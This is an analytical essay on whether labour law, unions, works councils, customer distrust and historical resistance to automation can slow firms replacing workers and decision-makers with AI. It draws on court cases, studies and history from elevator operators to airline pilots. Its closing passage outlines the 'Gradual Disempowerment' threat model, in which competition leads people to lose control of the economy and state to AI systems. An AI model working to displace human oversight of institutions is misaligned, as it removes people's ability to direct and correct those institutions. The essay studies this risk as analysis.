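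Officials in Beijing had already published a similar case. A worker named Liu had entered map data by hand since 2009, until his employer switched to AI and closed the division. An arbitration panel decided that the company had foreseen and chosen the change, so it couldn't make Liu bear the consequences. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, connects these decisions with the government's wish to keep the labor market stable while it pushes companies to adopt AI.

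Both workers won compensation, but neither stopped the handover to AI. Under China's Labor Contract Law, an employee who is lawfully dismissed usually gets one month's pay for each year of service, and one who is unlawfully dismissed can claim twice that or ask for the job back. In a hypothetical case, someone on Zhou's salary with five years' service would get 125,000 yuan for a lawful dismissal or 250,000 for an unlawful one. If AI does the job for almost nothing, the company would recover the 250,000 yuan in saved wages in ten months. For someone with more than 15 years' service, like Liu, recovering the double payment would take about two and a half years.

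As long as workers take the money, the rule only makes the handover more expensive, and the cost rises with seniority. This should encourage employers to automate the jobs of recent hires first, or to wait for people to leave. Large employers may also have a cheaper option, and might find it easier to justify replacing a whole department than one worker like Zhou. The same law permits mass layoffs after a "major technological innovation" if the employer has first tried to change the workers' contracts and still has too many people. This provision applies to cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and the employer must consult staff and notify the authorities.

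### What a works council can block

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone in a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has one, but these are mostly large and employ around 40% of private-sector workers.

A works council's strongest power over AI comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which requires an employer to get the council's consent before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Nearly all office software records who did what, so this rule applies to a great deal of AI. Since 2021, it has also been easier for a council that has to assess an AI system to consult an outside expert at the employer's expense.

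The rule concerns surveillance, though, not replacement. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT despite the works council's objections. Employees used their own accounts in a web browser, and the employer couldn't see what they did there, so the court found no monitoring. By the same logic, an insurer's works council could hold up an AI assistant that records how quickly each claims adjuster works, but the insurer might not need the council's consent for an AI that processes claims without any adjuster, because there would be nobody to monitor.

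When jobs are at stake, the council's rights are mainly financial. In a company with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate over a major change that would seriously disadvantage staff. The council can't forbid the change, but it can force management to accept a social plan, which typically includes severance pay. The process can still delay a handover by months, which matters more to a firm that expects its competitors to automate first.

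### Do unions discourage automation?

The evidence is mixed, partly because strong unions tend to be found in large, capital-intensive firms that would use more machines anyway. In a 2019 study based on a 2016 survey of German workplaces, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found less digital technology in workplaces with a works council, as one would expect if councils resist it. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more technology. Employees are probably more willing to hand over heavy lifting than decision-making.

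Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini examined more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and to use AI to analyze data. They adjusted for differences between workplaces, but these findings are still correlations.

A change in German law allows a better test. Companies incorporated before August 10, 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but newer ones with fewer than 500 employees did not. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) and found that worker representation increased companies' capital, both in total and per employee, and did not raise wages. Board representation evidently doesn't have to reduce investment in machinery, though workers with a third of the seats can't veto the board's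 decisions.

American unions may do more to deter innovation. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian (2017) compared firms where workers narrowly voted for a union with firms where they narrowly voted against one. Three years later, the unionized firms were producing 8.7% fewer patents. A firm may invest less in new technology if it expects the union to claim part of the profit. However, patents measure invention rather than automation, and a firm can stop inventing but still buy robots from other companies.

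These studies mostly involve robots and older software, which firms install over years, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an employer could replace people with AI agents that arrive as a software update. One finding about how firms cut jobs may still apply. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each industrial robot in Germany replaced about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, some 275,000 in total. Yet workers already employed in affected factories were no more likely to lose their jobs. Firms hired fewer young people instead, much as Hyundai can reduce its workforce by not replacing those who retire.

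### When protection makes machines attractive

Unions may also speed up automation by making labor more expensive. Giorgio Presidente (2023) found more investment in robots in countries with labor-friendly institutions, especially in industries where firms can't easily recover what they have spent on a factory. Workers there can demand higher pay once the factory exists, which gives the owners a reason to automate. Grace Lordan and David Neumark (2018) found a small, related effect of minimum wages in American data from 1980 to 2015. A one-dollar increase reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were in automatable occupations by 0.43 percentage points.

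Critics of labor regulation argue that it harms the workers it is meant to protect. Andrew Puzder, who ran the parent company of the restaurant chain Carl's Jr., argued in 2016 that higher minimum wages would push restaurants to automate. By the same reasoning, governments that want people to keep their jobs should make workers cheaper to employ and easier to dismiss.

Unions reply that weaker protection would mostly change who benefits from AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published with a research arm of the main American union federation, argues that employers already have more power than workers and that workers know best what AI is doing to their jobs. It supports the PRO Act, a proposed federal law that would make forming a union easier.

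Both arguments could be right in the invented claims department. Suppose adjusters cost $40 a claim because their union has raised their pay by 15%, and would otherwise cost about $35. The higher pay adds roughly $0.5 million a year to what the insurer saves by automating. That is less than the one-time $0.8 million cost of a strike, so the union discourages automation if the insurer plans one year ahead. Over two years the extra saving reaches $1.0 million, so the union encourages automation unless the union can strike again.

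Abolishing the union wouldn't save the adjusters' jobs, however. Without a strike, and if the AI makes no more errors than the adjusters do, the handover would cost the insurer $4 a claim for the AI and $11 in other costs, or $15 in total. To keep their jobs, the adjusters would have to work for less than that, a pay cut of well over half, and take another cut whenever the AI became cheaper. Lower wages could more plausibly protect workers from an expensive robot that is only slightly cheaper than a person.

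## Will customers refuse to deal with AI?

Customers who object to AI can restrain a firm by taking their business elsewhere, even when the workers at risk, such as an insurer's claims adjusters, have no union. This happens only if customers know that the firm uses AI and care about it. They also need a competitor that still employs people, and they must be willing to pay any extra it charges.

### Knowing that it's a machine

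Xueming Luo and colleagues tested the first condition in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). An Asian financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans, with each customer randomly assigned to a person or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it told customers at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

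Customers now have more trouble telling whether they are dealing with an AI. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, they chose it 73% of the time. An insurance claimant has even less to go on, because a refusal letter looks the same whether a person or an AI made the decision.

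### What customers object to

Surveys show that many customers distrust AI. The research firm Gartner (2026) asked 3,566 consumers and business buyers about generative AI in customer service. Half said it made their interactions easier, but 87% said the option of reaching a person was essential. In Gartner's early 2025 survey of 5,801 Americans, 54% trusted human agents more than AI for recommendations, while 32% trusted AI more.

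Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex service request. The poll recorded what people said they would do, so it doesn't show that customers are leaving, as the headline claims. Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents, commissioned the poll. About 85% of respondents said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Davison (2026), in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*, similarly reports that customers unwilling to use AI told Gartner that being able to switch to a person was the change most likely to win them over. Much of this distrust is therefore about AI that fails and gives customers no way to reach a person, and a firm can fix both problems while still handing customer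 service to AI.

People also use AI more readily than their survey answers suggest. In a 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans were uncomfortable with doctors relying on AI tools rather than on experience alone. Yet OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. In finance, the broker eToro surveyed 11,000 small investors in 2025 and found that 13% already used tools like ChatGPT to choose investments and about half were open to it.

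The contrast between what people say about AI and what they buy is sharpest in taxis. The motoring association AAA found in early 2025 that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. That spring, the price-comparison company Obi found that passengers in San Francisco paid an average of $20.43 for a driverless Waymo ride, 31% more than the $15.58 average for Uber. Lyft averaged $14.44. The two findings are compatible because nervous people presumably took an Uber, and a firm needs only enough willing customers to fill its cars.

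### After the first mistake

Distrust of AI often begins when people see it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people for accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, and let them bet on either their own judgment or a statistical model. About two-thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen it make mistakes did. Many rejected it even after seeing that its forecasts were better than their own. A Gartner survey suggests that customers react similarly, since only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

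Other experiments have found the opposite, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same second estimate and let them revise their guess. People moved 45% of the way toward the second estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

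These results are fairly consistent, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The type of work matters too. Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a person and that the task doesn't need to take their individual circumstances into account. Estimating the price of a roof meets both conditions, but a family would probably think that deciding whether their leak was sudden depends on their circumstances.

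Firms can also reduce the aversion by giving people some control over the AI's output. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust a model's forecasts slightly. About three-quarters of them chose to use the model, compared with about a third of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. An insurer could let claimants correct a few details of the AI's assessment, which might make them more comfortable without changing many payments.

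Newer studies suggest that the AI label now puts people off more than the service does. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that when people described their difficulties, AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but they felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, some of whom could choose to be interviewed by a person or an AI voice agent, and 78% of those chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 12% more likely to get an offer, although people made the hiring decisions. Someone who needs a job isn't in the same position as a paying customer, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to talk to machines.

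### Somewhere else to go, at a price

Even customers who know and care often stay where they are. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. Someone who keeps $10,000 in the average account gives up at least $320 a year. Some of that money has to be available for bills, but people who won't move the rest for the extra interest seem unlikely to move it because a chatbot irritates them.

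Keeping people may cost little, though. Suppose the invented insurer's 100,000 claims a year come from two million policies, each earning it $60 a year. The handover saves $36 a claim, which works out to $1.80 a policy. A rival that kept all its adjusters could cover the difference by charging each policyholder $1.80 more a year.

Losing a small share of its policyholders could also wipe out the insurer's gain. If its AI makes no more errors than people do, the insurer gains $1.7 million after allowing $0.6 million for lost custom. The handover would therefore stop being profitable if lost custom reached $2.3 million, which is about 38,000 policyholders, or 1.9% of the total. Far more than 2% of people tell pollsters that they distrust AI, but most policyholders don't make a claim in a given year, so they have little reason to find out whether a person or an AI would decide it. Of the four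 conditions, knowledge looks the least likely to be met here, and price looks like the smallest obstacle.

### Did Klarna and Duolingo lose customers?

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the standard example of a firm that went too far in replacing customer service staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

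Klarna's return to human staff began with a two-person pilot and was smaller than many headlines suggested. By November 2025, the company estimated that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, more than before the supposed retreat. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, reasonably concludes that complicated cases need human experts, but the headline wrongly presents the 700 as dismissed employees. Klarna's figure measured the assistant's workload, and outside contractors had previously done most of that work.

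There is also little sign that Klarna has lost business. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports that purchases through Klarna rose 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere. Klarna's shares plunged in August 2026, but *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* (Pizzolato, 2026) links the fall to a weaker forecast and the departure of its finance chief. Klarna is a weak test of whether customers will refuse to deal with AI, because shoppers usually use it through a button at a store's checkout and may never need its customer service.

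Users' objections to AI probably hurt Duolingo, the language-learning app. On April 28, 2025, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo declaring the company "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and would let teams hire only if they couldn't automate more. Users protested on social media, and some announced that they were deleting the app. Von Ahn wrote in May that he didn't see AI as replacing employees.

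| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% |
| July–September 2025 | 50.5 million | 36% |

Growth in daily users had already been slowing by two to five percentage points a quarter, so a fall of nine points stands out. If growth had slowed only to 46%, Duolingo would have had about two million more daily users that spring. Von Ahn blamed the backlash for growth at the low end of the company's expectations. But revenue rose 41% in the same quarter, and Duolingo released 148 AI-built courses within days of the memo. The protest slowed user growth somewhat and changed how the company talked about AI, but did not make it return the work to contractors.

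### Call centers

Call centers are losing staff, which suggests that customers are not widely refusing AI service. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall, and the latest fall was the steepest.

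In the Philippines, one of the largest providers of outsourced calls, contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with the decline that began in rich countries, since some of their work may have moved to Manila. AI also makes Filipino workers more productive, which can attract new clients. But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment growth there is slowing while export revenue still rises.

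A 5.3% fall is small given how much of the work AI can do. Customers' preference for dealing with a person may partly explain this, along with long outsourcing contracts and managers' caution. Gartner found in April 2026 that 31% of service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, but large layoffs were still rare. These figures don't isolate the effect of distrust, but they do show that it hasn't prevented a decline.

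### Business customers and banks

Business customers meet the four conditions more often than consumers do. They can ask a supplier in writing how it uses AI, they have lawyers who worry about the answer, and they can restrict that use in the contract. Capgemini, a consultancy that sells help with adopting AI, surveyed 1,500 executives at large firms for *Rise of Agentic AI* (2025). The share who trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. That may be algorithm aversion among firms, since more of them had by then seen an agent fail. The survey is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

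Business buyers are ambivalent about dealing with human sales representatives, too. In a 2026 Gartner survey, 69% preferred to check what AI told them with a sales representative, but 67% preferred to buy without one (TechIntelPro, *Gartner*, 2026).

After Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, customers could give an AI agent their bank login and let it manage their money. By mid-October, four of the biggest American banks were blocking such agents, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Albu reports that Citigroup still lets some approved services read account data, while Bank of America believes a person should approve money leaving an account.

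US banks have a serious reason to block third-party AI agents from customer accounts. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) explains that a transaction doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer shared the password. It is therefore unclear who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong place. Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical systems that identify agents can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They argue that organizations should admit only registered agents.

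Banks also profit from customers' inertia. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. An agent that moved idle cash to a better account would help the customer but reduce the bank's profit, so it is hard to tell how much of the banks' refusal is due to distrust.

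Whatever the motive, a bank can stop an agent by denying it the account it needs, which an unhappy consumer can't do. If banks applied the same policy to business accounts, an AI-run company would need a person to approve every payment. So far the restrictions apply to consumer accounts, and Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks let agents in. JPMorgan is building its own tools to handle the risk, which suggests that it expects to admit some agents eventually.

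### Laws that help distrust work

Legislators can supply two of the missing conditions for customers to refuse AI. Disclosure laws require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and a right to reach a person lets customers avoid the AI without changing companies.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California's bot law, since 2019 | A firm may not use an online bot to sell something while misleading people about its being a bot |
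| Utah's AI law, since 2024 | Most firms must disclose the AI if a customer asks |
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | People must know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious |
| EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, since June 2026 | A customer facing a chatbot or automated advice can ask for a person before signing |
| Spain's customer service law, compliance due December 2026 | Large firms may not rely on automated service alone, and must provide a person on request |
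| Keep Call Centers in America bill, not passed | Firms would disclose AI and transfer callers to a person in the United States on request |

Disclosure removed most of the chatbot's sales in Luo's experiment, but a general disclosure law might not have the same effect. Those customers got an unexpected sales call from a machine when few people had dealt with one. If every company has to give the notice, customers may ignore it as they ignore cookie notices. Most of these laws also cover only conversations, so customers wouldn't learn from the notice whether a person or a machine decided their claim.

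A right to reach a person is more useful because the customer doesn't have to find another firm or pay more. It also costs the firm little. If one in five of the insurer's claimants asked for a 15-minute conversation at $60 an hour, the insurer would spend $0.3 million a year, a twelfth of its saving. The value to customers depends on what the person is allowed to do, since an employee who can only read out the AI's decision provides only nominal oversight.

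The American bill could speed up the handover to AI. It targets foreign call centers as well as AI, and a company that can no longer save money by using workers in Manila has more reason to automate. The Straits Times notes that the prospect of such restrictions may lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines.

### When the customer sends an agent

Customers are also starting to hand their side of the conversation to AI. In Gartner's survey, they were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. Gartner therefore advises firms to rethink standalone chatbots. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced an assistant that looks for the best product and price and makes the purchase.

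An AI agent could help customers act on their distrust. It can compare insurers' complaint records, read the clause on automated decisions and switch companies every year, so firms would benefit much less from customers' inertia. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical obstacles and depositors' habits still hinder such switching in banking. A customer who prefers human adjusters could tell the agent to insist on them, provided insurers disclose who decides claims.

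Without that instruction, an agent has no reason to prefer a firm where a person answers, and it may favor firms where nobody does. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market of AI buyers and sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Newer models may shop more carefully. If they don't, an insurer whose staff take an hour to prepare a quote will lose the sale to an automated insurer that takes a second, even when the customer would have preferred to deal with a person.

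## How long did earlier resistance to automation last?

Customers have sometimes distrusted machines for decades. Elevators that passengers could operate themselves existed by about 1900, but people who found no operator inside often walked out, the historian Lee Gray says in Henn's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015). Henn reports that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with them. Unions and legislators have delayed other machines for periods ranging from 12 to nearly 50 years, and the rule that airliners must have two pilots is still in force.

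### Elevator operators

Fifty years probably overstates how long distrust delayed operatorless elevators. The first push-button elevators suited private houses and small apartment buildings, where few people wanted to ride at once. According to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the manufacturer Otis applied in May 1925 for patents on a system that could run a whole bank of elevators without operators. Counted from then, the delay in large buildings was closer to 25 years.

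On September 24, 1945, 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers in New York went on strike. According to Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2000), more than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around the streets for a week, and the strike cost the economy an estimated $100 million. An arbitrator then set terms favorable to the strikers.

The victory also showed landlords how much they depended on the operators. Henn considers the strike the turning point, after which building owners demanded a change and the elevator industry tried to reassure passengers. Advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. A recorded voice gave riders instructions, and a large red button let them stop the car.

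The city's elevator operators disappeared slowly. Freeman counts more than 24,000 in 1950 and 11,000 in 1970. Their union won termination pay, pensions and retraining for some of those who lost their jobs, but it couldn't stop automation from replacing them. The case is famous partly because it is unusual. The economist James Bessen examined 271 occupations from the 1950 census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation (Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*).

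### Firemen on engines without fires

The fireman on a steam locomotive shoveled coal and tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 most American railroads agreed to put firemen on nearly all of them. The agreement cost little at the time because the large railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), which President Reagan appointed to investigate the dispute. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the railroads were paying for tens of thousands of firemen.

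A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that thousands of these firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The two sides still couldn't agree, and in 1963 Congress imposed compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, which it had never done before, according to Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report* (1970). The arbitrators let the union keep firemen on 10% of freight and yard jobs in each district and let the railroads phase them out on the rest. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept their right to work. Over the next two years the railroads terminated about 18,000 others, many with severance pay.

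But the award lasted only two years, and once it expired the courts ruled that the railroads could make no further cuts under it. After another strike, a 1972 agreement kept firemen on mainly as trainee engineers. Training gave the job some purpose, and the union also argued that a second person could watch the track, make repairs and relieve the engineer. In 1985 the firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a national contract that could have sent their jobs to arbitration again. Emergency Board No. 208 then recommended that the railroads stop replacing firemen who left. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* reported that about 5,000 of the jobs remained. The union and the railroads signed a similar agreement that October.

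The requirement had lasted in some form for 48 years, including 22 after the arbitrators found the work unnecessary. Canadian railways had dropped firemen from freight trains earlier, but they could hardly compete for freight moving between American cities such as Chicago and Omaha. Trucks could compete for that freight, and the board cited their growing share of freight as a reason to settle.

### Dockworkers on two coasts

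West Coast dockworkers sold their restrictions on how employers could handle cargo. Since the 1930s their union had built up rules that limited the weight of each load, set the size of work gangs and made longshoremen handle some cargo more than once. In October 1960 it agreed to let employers use machines and smaller gangs with few restrictions. In return, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) committed employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

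The fund paid for retirement benefits and guaranteed registered workers a minimum weekly wage. The guarantee applied only if new methods reduced their hours, not if trade declined, and it would shrink if the money ran short. An illegal stoppage could cost the fund as much as $13,650 a day, so the employers were also paying to prevent stoppages.

Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, credits the agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. He also shows that the negotiators did not foresee how containers would allow warehouses and repair shops to move inland, and let office workers with computers plan the loading and check the cargo. The union has fought over that work ever since, including in a 2012 strike by a few hundred clerks.

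Opinions differ on whether the members got a good deal. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* calls the deal submission to a speed-up that also divided the workforce into unequal groups. According to Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote that members accepted the machines partly because they made the work easier.

The East Coast union resisted only a few years longer. After a strike in 1964, it accepted smaller gangs in New York in exchange for a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year, according to Freeman. Containers still carried only 3% of the port's general cargo in 1966, so the union had bargained before most of the machinery arrived. By 1989 some 8,000 longshoremen were moving 50% more goods than 35,000 had moved in 1954, though part of the drop in workers came from a campaign against casual hiring. Levinson found that a tax on containers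 was still funding payments to displaced New York longshoremen in 2005, about four decades after the union accepted smaller gangs.

### Jobs for life at the newspapers

The printers who set type for New York's newspapers had a near veto over automation. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes their right to reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print, after which they melted down the unused type. When publishers pressed for computerized typesetting, the printers struck for 114 days in the winter of 1962–63. They won strict limits on using punched tape to run typesetting machines, a ban on layoffs due to the tape, and a share of the savings. Later the New York Post gave up on a typesetting computer because the union wanted half of the wages it would save, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

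Newspapers outside the union's control didn't wait to automate. Sherman (2012), in *The Long Goodbye*, notes that the Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, rushed to install computers. It was too far away to take many readers from New York's papers, but television could draw them away, and it gained viewers and reporters during the strike. Sherman argues that the strike helped put four of New York's seven dailies out of business, although several were already in financial trouble.

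In 1974 the Daily News published without its printers, which destroyed most of their bargaining power. They still won an eleven-year contract with lifetime jobs for 1,785 people, 810 of them at The New York Times (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). The papers also offered a $2,500 bonus for retiring and six months of paid leave. In exchange, the papers could automate without limit and leave jobs unfilled when people left. The printers approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41 (Time, *New York Goes Modern*).

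The Times set its last page in hot metal in July 1978, but one printer with a guaranteed job was still on its payroll in 2012. The Washington Post gave its printers a similar guarantee in 1974, and management offered them buyouts every two or three years, according to APWU (2003).

### A man on foot with a red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to run a steam vehicle on a public road. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, to warn riders and help with frightened horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, but somebody still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead.

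The law was meant for heavy traction engines, and nobody sold gasoline cars until two decades later. By the early 1890s French and German firms were selling them, but a British motorist still legally needed an attendant on foot. Wealthy enthusiasts campaigned for a change, and from November 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and gave them a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which regulators reduced to 12.

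The requirement for a walking attendant lasted 31 years, but it held back the modern car for only about the last ten. No union had bargained for the job, and the attendants received no compensation. The French car industry stayed ahead of Britain's until the First World War, though the law was probably only one of the reasons.

### Two pilots

American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Airbus and Cathay Pacific have worked on letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The problems included fatigue, sudden illness and the loss of a colleague who catches mistakes. No major regulator lets airlines fly large passenger jets with one pilot, so airlines that keep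 two face no competition from airlines that use one.

Resistance to shrinking cockpit crews has continued despite earlier cuts. Long-haul crews once included a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit, but in 1981 a presidential task force found that new jets could fly safely with two. The flight engineer's job disappeared as airlines retired their older planes.

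Airlines keep the second pilot partly because removing one would save little. If a copilot costs $200 an hour (an invented figure), removing one from an eight-hour flight with 300 passengers would save about $5 a passenger. A single crash could cost the airline far more than years of such savings. Something similar happened on New York's subway in the early 1960s, when the transit union threatened to strike over a crewless shuttle train. Freeman reports that the city agreed to keep a motorman on board during the trial, found the savings disappointing and eventually abandoned the train.

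### What the dates can and can't show

| Brake | How long it held | Rivals outside it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operators | About 25 years in large buildings | Landlords who automated | A substitute that passengers accepted; some severance and pensions |
| Firemen on diesels | 48 years, 1937–1985 | Trucks; railways in Canada | Arbitration with severance, then attrition |
| West Coast dock rules | About 25 years, to 1960 | Few for local cargo | A $29 million buyout |
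| New York printers' veto | 12 years from the 1962 strike | Non-union papers; television | Lifetime jobs, then attrition |
| British road attendants | 31 years, 1865–1896 | French and German carmakers | Repeal, without compensation |
| Two airline pilots | Still in force | No single-pilot airlines | Not ended |

Averaging these figures and applying the result to AI would be a mistake. People remember these cases because the resistance was dramatic or the rule came to look absurd, while historians have little to write about a union that lost in a month. The starting dates are also debatable. For example, printers had controlled their work since long before the 1962 strike, but computerized typesetting was not much older than the strike itself.

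The dockworkers and printers secured pay or jobs for people already in the trade and gave up jobs that later entrants might have held. Freeman calls the security they won for one generation a "magnificent accomplishment", but finds that New York's unions generally couldn't protect jobs for the next one.

### Does it matter whose side the government takes?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that resistance succeeds when people with political power side with the workers. Before the Industrial Revolution, European rulers often blocked machines that replaced craftsmen, because unemployed craftsmen might riot and the rulers gained little from the machines. In 1551, for example, England banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth. Later, merchants and manufacturers gained influence in Parliament, and competition with other countries made machinery more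 valuable to the state. When the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Frey thinks workers who can vote might again persuade governments to restrict technology that replaces them.

The thesis fits the Luddites well but fits the English farm laborers' revolt of 1830 badly. Laborers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which did work they depended on for winter wages. Most of the laborers couldn't vote. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale, and they judged the revolt the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

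Frey could answer that some local magistrates sympathized with the laborers and urged farmers to give up the machines. Threshing machines also saved little where winter labor was cheap, so a modest risk of arson could outweigh the benefit. That means the size of the saving matters as well as political power. The American cases raise a similar difficulty. President Kennedy publicly criticized the printers in 1963, and Congress forced the firemen into arbitration the same year, yet both groups held out for another decade or more because a strike could still do great damage. Political support seems to help workers win a brake on automation, but they don't always need that support to keep it.

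### How AI differs from a diesel engine

Earlier machines gave both sides time to adjust. The printers' contract ran for eleven years, and the Times took four of those years to finish converting its composing room. AI can change a great deal within the term of one contract. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research work to about a quarter of it in roughly six months. Negotiators who sign a four-year agreement can't know which tasks they are bargaining over. Even the dockworkers' negotiators, who understood cranes and forklifts well, missed the effect of computers.

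The machines also took over particular tasks and left managers in charge. After diesel engines and typesetting computers arrived, railroad managers still decided which freight to carry, and editors still chose the front page. AI can take over such decisions too. This may create a brake that the earlier cases lacked, because managers who fear for their own jobs can delay a purchase more easily than a printer could. But few managers have a union, and an owner who wants the savings can overrule them.

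Compensation also works differently when the aim is to keep people in control. If the insurer promised its 33 claims adjusters jobs for life and 8% of them left each year, 14 would still be on the payroll after ten years, but AI could have decided every claim since the first day. The promise would protect the adjusters' income, as a similar promise did for the printers, without keeping any of them in charge of decisions. A union deciding whether to accept such an offer would consider its members' wages, but would have much less reason to consider what other people might lose if nobody directed the company.

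## Do the brakes survive competition between firms and between governments?

A union contract or a national law restrains only some firms, and those firms may lose business to competitors it doesn't cover. Governments also compete for investment, jobs and tax revenue. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that this competition will weaken the brakes. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system rebels and AI improves only gradually.

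In outline, the argument is:

1. Companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, competition rewards firms that replace people and let AI make decisions. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind.
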